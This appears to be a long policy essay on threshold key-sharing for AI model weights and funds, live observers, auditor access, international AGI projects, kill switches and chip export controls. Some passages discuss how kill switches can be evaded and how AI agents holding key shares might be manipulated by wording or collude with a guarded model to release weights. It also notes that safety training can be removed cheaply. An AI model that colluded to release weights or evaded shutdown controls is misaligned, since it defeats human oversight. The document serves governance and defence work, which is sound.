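Suppose an engineer needs to load a model on a test server. The policy requires a second person's approval and limits access to four hours.

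| Time | What happens | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer requests the weights for server 12 | A staff number, the model, the server and the reason |
| 14:06 | A colleague approves | A second staff number, which is on the list of approvers |
| 14:07 | The HSM releases the data key to server 12 | The HSM's own record, which matches the approval |
| 14:07 to 18:00 | The engineer works | How much data leaves the server, but not what it contains |
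| 18:00 | Access ends | A message from the server that it has erased the key and the weights |

Suppose that at 14:09 the HSM also releases the key to server 40, without an approval. The observer gets an alert within seconds and phones the security team, which disconnects the server at 14:24. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could have copied a compressed half-terabyte version of the weights in the first seven minutes. If the connection were limited to 1 megabit per second, the thief would have about 113 megabytes by 14:24, or 0.02% of that version. Live observation of weights is therefore of little use unless a low bandwidth limit or something else slows the thief down.

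### A payment

The $500 million fund described earlier gives an observer more time. It pays only approved suppliers, and changing a supplier's details takes four holders and 14 days. Suppose an administrator has secretly replaced a supplier's account number in the approved list.

| Time | What happens | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Finance staff submit an order for $100 million | The amount, the invoice and the payee's account number |
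| Tuesday 16:00 | The third holder signs, and the 72-hour wait begins | Which three holders signed |
| Tuesday 16:05 | The observer's software checks the order | A new account number, with no record that four holders approved it |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The observer phones the supplier and raises an alarm | The supplier's reply that it hasn't changed banks |
| Thursday 11:00 | Two holders cancel the payment | The cancellation and both signatures |

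Without the alarm, the money would have left on Friday at 16:00. The observer caught the fraud by keeping a separate copy of the supplier's old details and checking the actual order with separate software. An observer who relied on the holders' screen could have missed a false order like the one in the Bybit theft.

### What an observer adds

An observer improves detection without adding another key for thieves to steal. Adding a sixth holder to a 3-of-5 key and keeping the threshold at three would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.12% to 0.22%. Adding an observer instead leaves it at 0.12%, as long as the observer's login can't approve anything or change any rules.

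The observer can't outvote a corrupt quorum. If three of the fund's five holders are corrupt, the observer's alarm can still lead to a payment being cancelled, because any two holders can cancel it and two are still honest. If four are corrupt, the one honest holder can't cancel it alone. A log might still help a court recover money or punish the people responsible, but it can't bring back stolen weights.

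An alarm also needs to reach someone who isn't involved. If the observer suspects the chief executive, a report to the chief executive's staff probably won't achieve much. The contract should name independent directors, and perhaps a regulator, whom the observer can contact directly, and set a deadline for their reply.

### Seeing only what the company provides

A company can satisfy an observer by withholding the records that would cause concern. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate the difference access makes. The reviews covered risks from AI models rather than keys, but an observer of keys would face the same problem.

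The October review was fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. They thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

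This gave the public useful information it wouldn't otherwise have had. But reviewers who work from a company's own account can't easily tell what it omits. An observer of keys who received only a monthly summary would have a similar problem, so they should get the original log entries as they appear.

METR had much more access for its next review. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

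Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and its redactions limited what METR could publish about the pace of progress. But METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An observer of key management should have a similar right to say publicly that a company has withheld logs, so that readers know about the gap without learning what the logs contain.

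Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

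The objection about authority is correct, and the comparison with banking makes a voluntary arrangement look stronger than it is. Observation is still useful, because an observer can reveal a problem without having the power to fix it. But a company could end the access just when the observer finds something serious. A contract could require several months' notice and let the observer announce any earlier cut-off, although only a law could stop a company from refusing to renew the contract.

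### Talking to staff

Logs can show that two people approved a request but not that a manager pressured them into it. To find that out, an observer has to talk to staff, and staff have to believe it's safe to answer.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, put this in doubt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

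OpenAI disputes their account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. In the same statement, OpenAI referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but it didn't publish the evidence. The researchers said in an open letter that they had worked within OpenAI's norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives.

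Outsiders can't tell from this whether the researchers or OpenAI are right. If the researchers are, employees can lose their jobs for doing what an observer depends on, and if OpenAI is, secrets can leak through contact with an observer. A written agreement would help in either case. It should say what staff may discuss, give them a confidential way to contact the observer that managers can't monitor, and require an independent person to review any dismissal that involves such contact. Staff may still hesitate, because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss them.

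### Keeping the observer from leaking secrets

Even an observer with no key share can have information worth stealing. They can learn from a log of approvals who can open the weights, which servers hold them and when few people are on duty. This information would help a thief choose whom to bribe.

RUSI's report offers a way to decide how much an outsider should see. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and describe three levels of access to a model:

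- **Black-box:** the outsider can question the model and read its replies.
- **Grey-box:** the outsider also gets some internal information, and may be able to adjust the model with further training.
- **White-box:** the outsider gets the weights, the training data and full documentation.

Evaluators may need one of these levels to find dangerous abilities in a model. An observer of approvals needs none of them, which is a good reason to keep the two jobs separate. The observer does need information about the developer's systems, and the report rates access to computing infrastructure as high-risk for both stolen logins and access that continues after it should have ended. These ratings are indicative expert judgments from a project Google supported, but the concern is reasonable. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts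 and used them to copy large amounts of customer data.

A developer can avoid much of this risk by sending logs to the observer over a one-way connection, so the observer never has to log in to the developer's systems. The developer can replace names in the logs with staff numbers and let the observer request a name when investigating an alert. If an outsider does need a login, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, session logs and automatic expiry. They also suggest checking an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring both sides to report breaches.

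### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors may soon be more common at AI companies. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

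The commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that the companies signed in September. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that it appears to have no legal force. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the government's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action.

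The auditors' announced job is to monitor "model safety", which may not include tracking who opens the weights or spends the training budget. A company could add this to the auditor's contract at little cost, first by giving the auditor a live copy of its approval logs and of every change to its approval rules. The auditor would also need a way to report directly to the board's independent committee, because management hires the auditor and might be responsible for the problem being reported.

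## Who should hold the key shares?

An observer can expose a corrupt quorum but can't outvote it, so the safety of a split key depends heavily on who holds the shares. Handing out shares is much like writing a voting rule, because it determines who can act and who can block everyone else. Less obviously, it also determines who can destroy the key.

### Shares as votes

Holders don't all need the same number of shares. Suppose A, B, C and D share a key in one of two ways:

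| Shares | Needed | Groups that can act |
|---|---|---|
| A has three; B, C and D have one each | Four | A with any one of the others |
| A has two; B, C and D have one each | Three | A with any one of the others, or B, C and D together |

Under either rule, A can't act alone but needs only one other key holder to agree. The rules differ when A refuses. If A has three shares and four are required, the other holders can't act without A, because they have only three between them. If A has two shares and three are required, the others have enough to act without A.

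The number of shares someone holds can be a poor guide to their power. The Shapley–Shubik index is a better one. It supposes that the holders agree one at a time, and counts how many of the 24 possible orders have a given holder's agreement reaching the threshold. When A has three shares, A's agreement is decisive in every order except those where A goes first, which is 18 of the 24, or 75%, although A has only half the shares. When A has two shares, A is decisive only in second or third place, which is 12 orders, or 50%.

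A's veto adds almost nothing to security here. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a thief has about a 0.7% chance of getting the key under either rule, but the veto raises the chance of missing a quorum from 2.8% to 10.1%. If A's device is destroyed and there is no backup, the key is lost. The best reason to give someone a veto is that they won't take part without one.

The United States got such a veto in Intelsat, an organisation that several countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the AI research organisation Forethought, describes the rules. The US started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement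 dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever.

Key shares have no built-in timetable for breaking a deadlock. The holders could leave a spare share with a trustee who releases it after 60 days of deadlock, but they would have to trust the trustee not to release it early.

### Comparing the possible holders

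| Holders | Collusion | Coercion | Expertise | Deadlock | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Easy, since they work together | One manager can threaten all their jobs | High | Unlikely | To the employer |
| The company's board | Harder, unless the chief executive chose the directors | Large shareholders may be able to replace them | Mixed | Unlikely | To the company |
| An outside trust | Hard if the trustees are independent | Mainly from courts and the local government | Trustees must hire it | Possible | To the trust's written purposes |
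| One government | Easy if all the holders answer to one leader | The leader can give orders | Varies by agency | Possible after an election | Set by public law |
| Several countries | Hardest, except among close allies | Strong states can pressure weak ones | Varies by country | Most likely | Set by treaty, and hard to enforce |

Company staff are the best choice for guarding against a rogue engineer or an outside thief, because they understand the requests and can meet within an hour, but they are a poor choice for guarding against the chief executive. Directors can refuse the chief executive, but they owe their duty to the company, which may profit from something that endangers the public. A trust can have a written duty to the public, but its trustees still need an adviser to tell them whether a request to decrypt the weights makes sense. If that adviser works for the company, the company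 regains most of its influence over the decision.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could share control over risky training runs. It cites as a precedent permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Governments can also give holders of key shares powers that a company can't take away.

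However, a government can limit knowledge of a project to very few people. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman didn't know about it as vice president. Five key holders from five agencies may seem independent but all obey the same president.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a project run by the US government have a civilian board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to approve or stop the training of large models. Suitable experts could be hard to find, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey the report cites hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

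One model for this board is the agency that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. No more than three of the agency's five members may belong to the same political party. With a 3-of-5 key, that limit would let one party use the key alone, so the board would need either a limit of two members per party or a threshold of four shares.

Giving key shares to more countries makes collusion harder but slows agreement. *Lit review of some international organisations* quotes the general rule that requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but lowers a member's risk of being outvoted and exploited. Bostrom also doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets.

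No group does well on everything, so a mixture of holders seems best, and how their shares combine matters as much as who they are. Suppose three company staff and three outsiders share a 4-of-6 key. If all the staff collude, they need only one outsider, and with an independent 5% chance of corrupting each, they have a 14% chance of corrupting at least one. The developer could instead split the key into two parts that are both necessary, then split one part 2-of-3 among the staff and the other 2-of-3 among the outsiders. The staff would then need two outsiders, and their chance would fall to 0.7%. International organisations use a similar rule, the concurrent majority, which requires a majority in each of several blocs.

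### A key shared by nine countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a detailed proposal for countries to share a key. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Member countries would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

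The project would have nine founding members. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would be included because they are essential to making advanced chips. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the note with fuller footnotes, suggests Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. Half the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches.

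Both measures are meant to guard against the US taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Forethought worries that a single country in control of superhuman AI could become a world dictatorship. It expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks because each member fears losing power to the others. The project would also need very strong security against non-members, who might steal the weights and build more advanced systems unsafely.

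The threshold of six fits these nine countries well. The Five Eyes have five shares, one too few to unlock the weights by themselves. The four chip-making countries can't unlock them by themselves either, but together they can stop the other five from doing so.

The key shares don't match the votes, though. The US would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. It could also block any major decision, such as releasing a model's weights, because these would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Yet any six of the other founders could decrypt the weights without the US, however the vote went.

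If the founders wanted control of the key to match the votes, they could give the US four shares and the other eight countries one each, and require nine of the 12 to use the key. Without the US, the other countries would be one share short, and the US would need five of them. But the US could make the key permanently unusable by erasing its four shares.

MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable. The US might also refuse to join. Forethought concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" kill switches controlled by other countries, and offers a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would restrain the US less, because if it owned half the chips and the other eight countries destroyed theirs,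 it would still have its own half and a working model.

### Why withholding a key doesn't stop a running model

A server that has already loaded the weights no longer needs the key. If American soldiers took over a data centre while the model was running, it would keep running even if the other eight founders refused every later request for the key. The soldiers would have to avoid restarting the servers unless they managed to copy the weights out of memory, after which they would never need the key again.

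The kill switches are meant to deal with this, but a state that controls the building can cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. Bostrom instead proposes that each country periodically send the data centres a signed message. The data centres would run only while enough of these messages arrived, so cutting the cable would shut them down.

The number of messages required to keep the data centres running determines how many countries must stay silent to halt them. If any six of nine countries should be able to halt them, the required number must be four, because only three messages arrive when six countries stay silent. If any one country could halt them, all nine messages would have to arrive, and a 1% chance of each going missing would stop the project about 8.6% of the time. Forethought gives all the leaders access to the switches but doesn't settle whether one leader could use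 them alone.

Whoever occupies the building could still change the software that checks for messages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building the check into thousands of small circuits in each future AI chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Each approval might last for days so that the chips keep working through a network failure, but a state that seized them could also use them for that long.

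Another option is never to keep the whole model in one building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a setup where an internationally monitored data centre does a small but crucial part of the calculation, such as one layer of the model, and a country's own machines do the rest. Soldiers who seized those machines would have an incomplete model. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have done little work on splitting models for this purpose, and one open question is how much computing it would take to rebuild the missing part. A state that had 99 of 100 layers and a building full of chips might be able to rebuild the missing layer with fairly little computing.

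Spreading data centres across several countries gives the other members something to seize in return if the US defects, which might make it less willing to do so. This arrangement protects chips better than weights, because the US would need only one complete copy of the weights on American soil.

Leaving the US out would remove the most powerful potential defector. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries other than the US and China, and advises it to minimise its use of computing power in non-member states. But by the paper's figures, the US had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so such a project would start far behind. One of the members would also have to host the machines, and it could seize them too.

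### Unrecorded copies and urgent repairs

A single unencrypted copy would defeat the scheme. If an engineer at the company that trained the model kept one late checkpoint on a drive, somebody else could run the model while nine governments spent weeks negotiating over the key. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, in a multinational project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder.

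The founders could reduce the risk by splitting the key before training starts, so that the servers encrypt even the first checkpoint under it, and by strictly limiting outbound bandwidth throughout, but they could never prove that no stray copy exists. A project that took over a model from an existing company would be worse off, because the company's staff would have had access to the weights for months before the founders received their shares.

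The founders might instead refuse to use the key when they should. Suppose someone discovers a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the servers that hold the weights. The fix changes the approved software, so the founders have to authorize it, and four of them could withhold approval to win concessions in an unrelated trade dispute.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes to avoid deadlock in general by giving the other countries a say in relatively few decisions and letting the US run the project from day to day. This is sensible for restarting servers and hiring staff, but riskier for repairs to the software that handles the weights, because a malicious "repair" could send the weights elsewhere. It would be safer to let the operators shut down vulnerable servers immediately but make them wait for six founders to approve before installing anything new. Customers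 would lose service in the meantime, but nobody could use an emergency to take the weights.

### Separate thresholds for unlocking, stopping and destroying

Unlocking weights, stopping a model and destroying a key go wrong in different ways, so they shouldn't all need the same number of approvals. Here is one possible set of rules for the nine founders:

| Power | If the holders use it wrongly | Approvals |
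|---|---|---|
| Stop the model for a day | Lost time | One |
| Keep it stopped for longer | Growing losses | Four |
| Unlock the weights or restart the model | Possible theft or harm that nobody can reverse | Six |
| Destroy the key | Permanent loss of the encrypted weights | Seven, after a delay |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar ladder inside a government project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and resuming would take a supermajority of the board. Someone could claim to be worried about safety in order to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour limits the damage. Letting staff only request a pause would be too slow if a dangerous model could escape control within minutes.

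The rule for destroying a key is harder to enforce than the others. A 6-of-9 key is lost once fewer than six shares remain, so any four holders can destroy it by erasing their shares. In general, if it takes m of n holders to use a key, any n − m + 1 of them can destroy it. Requiring more holders to use a key therefore makes it easier to destroy.

The founders would need share backups that no single holder could erase if destruction were to require seven approvals. A government that wanted a real veto might object, but backups are probably still worthwhile if the key protects the only copy of a very expensive model.

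Remote switches also conflict with isolation. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the data centres off outside networks, which rules out a remote shutdown device. The president would have to order someone on site to stop the machines, and a foreign leader couldn't rely on that person. A one-way link that carries short signed messages into the building, and nothing out, might make remote shutdown compatible with isolation.

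Any of these rules works only while the model stays on hardware that the key holders can shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward if they are contained in data centres. Once copies are running on strangers' computers, the number of governments that vote to stop them no longer matters.

### A cryptographic kill switch

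*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an online post, proposes a model that couldn't work at all without its key holders. It would combine homomorphic encryption with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding what a program contains while it runs. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The developer trains and runs the model entirely on encrypted data.
2. It splits the key among secret custodians, so that m of n must take part before anyone can send the model readable text or receive any from it.
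3. An obfuscated program combines the shares, so nobody ever sees the whole key.
4. The custodians watch what goes in and out for signs of bad behaviour.
5. If they see any, they destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible.

After step 5, the model could keep computing, but it couldn't interpret outside input or produce readable output. Unlike an ordinary split key, this scheme could disable a copy that is already running.

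One critic replied that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the switch was never the weak part. An AI that can communicate with people might threaten the key holders, or be so helpful that nobody wants to turn it off until it is too late. Another critic pointed out that people have to read the unencrypted output to notice that something is wrong, which makes them the weakest part of the system.

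The proposer agreed about the people and described the scheme as a marginal improvement that developers could use alongside a physical switch. Its main advantage is that stolen weights would be useless without the key, whereas a thief can run ordinary weights somewhere the switch doesn't reach. Custodians whose identities are secret would also be harder to threaten.

The advantage over a physical switch is real, but secrecy has a drawback that the exchange doesn't address. If nobody knows who the custodians are, nobody can check that they are competent or that five of them don't work for the same employer. The custodians would also have to approve every message to and from the model, which the proposer admits would be a bottleneck. If their devices approved messages automatically, the custodians could review them only after they had gone through.

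The scheme is impractical for now because homomorphic encryption is already too slow for running large models, and the scheme would also use it for training. According to the post, such a system would probably be unable to compete with an ordinary one. A physical switch and a split key for the stored weights would provide much of the benefit today.

### Should AI agents hold shares?

An AI agent could be a diligent approver. It can answer at 3 a.m., read every line of a payment order, compare the order with the contract, and give the hundredth request of the day the same attention as the first. An agent that used separate software to decode the false Bybit order might have noticed that the order would run external code.

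Holding a share, however, is different from approving a request. An agent has no physical storage of its own, so its share has to sit on a server as an online key. Anyone who can change the agent's instructions, replace its model or take over that server can use the share and is therefore its real holder. An agent also can't go to prison or lose a professional licence, so legal duty falls on its operator, which will often be the company the key is supposed to restrain.

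Several agents that run on the same model may amount to only one holder. Suppose two of the five holders of a 3-of-5 key are such agents, and an attacker finds a wording that persuades the model to approve a false request. The attacker then has two shares and needs only one of the three people. If each person has a 5% chance of approving the request, the attacker has a 14% chance of success, compared with 0.12% against five independent holders who each have the same 5% chance. Using models from different developers would help, but they may still share training data and fall for similar tricks.

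When the key protects an AI model's weights, the agent might also be a copy of that model or a closely related one, and could have its own reasons to let the weights out. The model it guards might also persuade it to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse worries about this even with people, and would keep the staff member who carries out emergency pauses away from the model so that it can't manipulate them. An agent that reads the model's requests all day would not have that separation.

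For now, developers should let AI agents object to requests but not count their approval towards the threshold. An agent could hold a suspicious payment or decryption for an hour and explain the problem to the human holders, who could overrule it with one more signature than usual. An attacker who took over the agent could cause delays but couldn't unlock anything. The human holders would still have to read the requests themselves, which they may stop doing once they're used to the agent catching mistakes. The developer could occasionally test them by sending a harmless fake request and telling the agent to let it through.

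## How does controlling keys differ from controlling computing power?

A split key can stop people from opening an existing model, but not from training a new one. Doing so takes thousands of chips, so many proposals for governing AI target the chips. Compute governance covers rules and technical measures that apply to AI chips, data centres and the computing power they supply, such as export licences, inspections and chips that won't run without permission.

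### Files, payments and chips

| | Weight keys | Control of funds | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Copies of a trained or partly trained model | Payments for chips, electricity and rented computing | Chips and what people run on them |
| When it acts | From the first saved checkpoint until the last copy is gone | Before and during training | Before training, during it and whenever the model runs |
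| Who can impose it | The developer, or a government that can compel the developer | The developer's board, lenders and investors | Mainly governments with chip makers or data centres on their soil |
| What outsiders can verify | That approvals follow the rules, but not that no stray copy exists | Payments from a known account, but not from others | How many chips there are and where; with more difficulty, what they are doing |
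| What failure looks like | A leak that nobody notices and nobody can reverse | A wrongful payment, or a run that somebody else pays for | Smuggled chips, or a hidden training run |

Most of these differences arise because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, while anyone can copy a file. A government can count chips as they leave the factory, but it needs the developer's cooperation to find out who can decrypt a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together.

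### A thief with the weights but few chips

Key management can prevent this theft but can't help after it happens. The developer's control of its own funds doesn't help either, because the thief spends someone else's money.

A shortage of chips limits only how widely the thief can use the model. Suppose 64 chips, the minimum recommended for Kimi K3, produce 5,000 tokens a second. That would serve 100 people at 50 tokens a second each, far too few for a commercial service but plenty for a criminal gang planning a cyberattack. The thief would need many more chips to run thousands of copies as agents or to train a better model.

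Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A frontier model might cost more to alter, but no plausible limit on large training runs would catch work this small.

### A rival with chips and no need of the weights

Keys and payment rules at one developer don't restrain a rival that trains its own model with its own money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Guarding the weights well would prevent that company from catching up sooner by stealing them, but only limits on chips could make it take longer.

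The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, issued a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires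 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary.

The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each value it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

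If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, 750 of them would take over ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, a scale US regulators have used to define the most advanced models. They could do the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, in about five months. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to frontier training but not to smaller projects. It would hardly hinder the thief in the first case, since 750 chips make 11 groups of 64.

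Splitting a large order among several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers". It also explains that a supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips installed years ago may also need a new licence if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

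The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but hasn't become law.

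Enforcement is another weakness. Gomes describes how the US Justice Department broke up a smuggling network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or seven times the new threshold. Gomes also argues that export controls alone can't prevent capable models, because DeepSeek built R1 under them. This is right, but R1's success doesn't show how much more the company could have achieved with unlimited chips.

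### Leaders who have the weights and the chips

In the third case, a developer's executives want a training run that their board or key holders haven't approved. If they plan to train an existing model further, outside key holders can refuse to decrypt its weights. This works unless the executives can copy the decrypted weights from a running server. If they plan to train a new model from scratch, they don't need the old weights, and they can leave the new checkpoints unencrypted or encrypt them with their own key.

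Refusing to pay may work better, depending on who owns the chips. Suppose the run takes 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 H100s, at the same speed as before:

- **Time:** 20,000 chips do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.
- **Cost of renting:** 20,000 chips for 145 days is 69.6 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the developer pays $174 million.
- **Cost of using its own chips:** at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run uses about 97,000 megawatt-hours. At $80 each, the electricity costs about $7.8 million.

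The prices are illustrative, but the gap between renting and owning would be large at any realistic prices. A quorum that controls a training fund can stop the renter by withholding $174 million. If a developer owns its chips and would otherwise have used them for other work, the run adds nothing to its electricity bill, so the quorum may have no payment to refuse.

Credit also weakens the control. If a cloud company bills at the end of each month and allows 30 days to pay, the run can go on for 60 days, or 41% of its length, before the first payment is due. An executive could also find an investor who pays the supplier directly. Releasing money in stages helps only if the developer has no chips or credit of its own.

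A company can set up control of funds for itself, as it can with a split key. Like compute governance, this control acts on what a training run needs, but it covers chips only while they are for sale or rent.

An outside authority with power over the chips could stop the run regardless of who paid for it. Current US export law provides no such authority, since it doesn't restrict an American company that trains a model for itself at home. Scher and colleagues propose filling this gap with an agreement, led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The executives' run is a hundred times the 10²⁴ limit, and 20,000 chips would be hard to hide from inspectors who already had a list of them.

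| Case | Weight keys | Control of funds | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with weights, few chips | Can prevent the theft, but no use afterwards | No effect | Limits how many copies the thief can run |
| Rival with chips | Prevent a shortcut through theft | No effect | Can slow or stop training |
| Leaders with both | Can block further training of an existing model, if outsiders hold enough shares | Can block a run that needs new money | Can block any large run, if an outside authority can inspect or switch off the chips |

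The executives could get around each measure on its own by training a model from scratch, using chips they already own, or keeping the run small. Combining the measures makes this harder. For example, a small run is most useful if it starts from an existing frontier model, which requires the key.

### The rise and fall of a licence for exporting weights

For a time, the US planned to control the export of weights as well as chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule created a licence requirement for sending the weights of certain models to any other country. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less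 computation than the largest published one. BIS thought no existing model met the conditions.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Trump administration was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule that restricted remote access to chips also formally removed it. The US therefore no longer has a licence requirement written specifically for model weights.

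The loss matters less for theft, because someone who steals weights is already breaking the law and won't apply for a licence. The rule would have been more useful against a developer's own leaders. An executive who wanted to move a model to a foreign data centre would have needed the government's permission even if every key holder at the company agreed.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model without a general rule. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both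 models for all customers.

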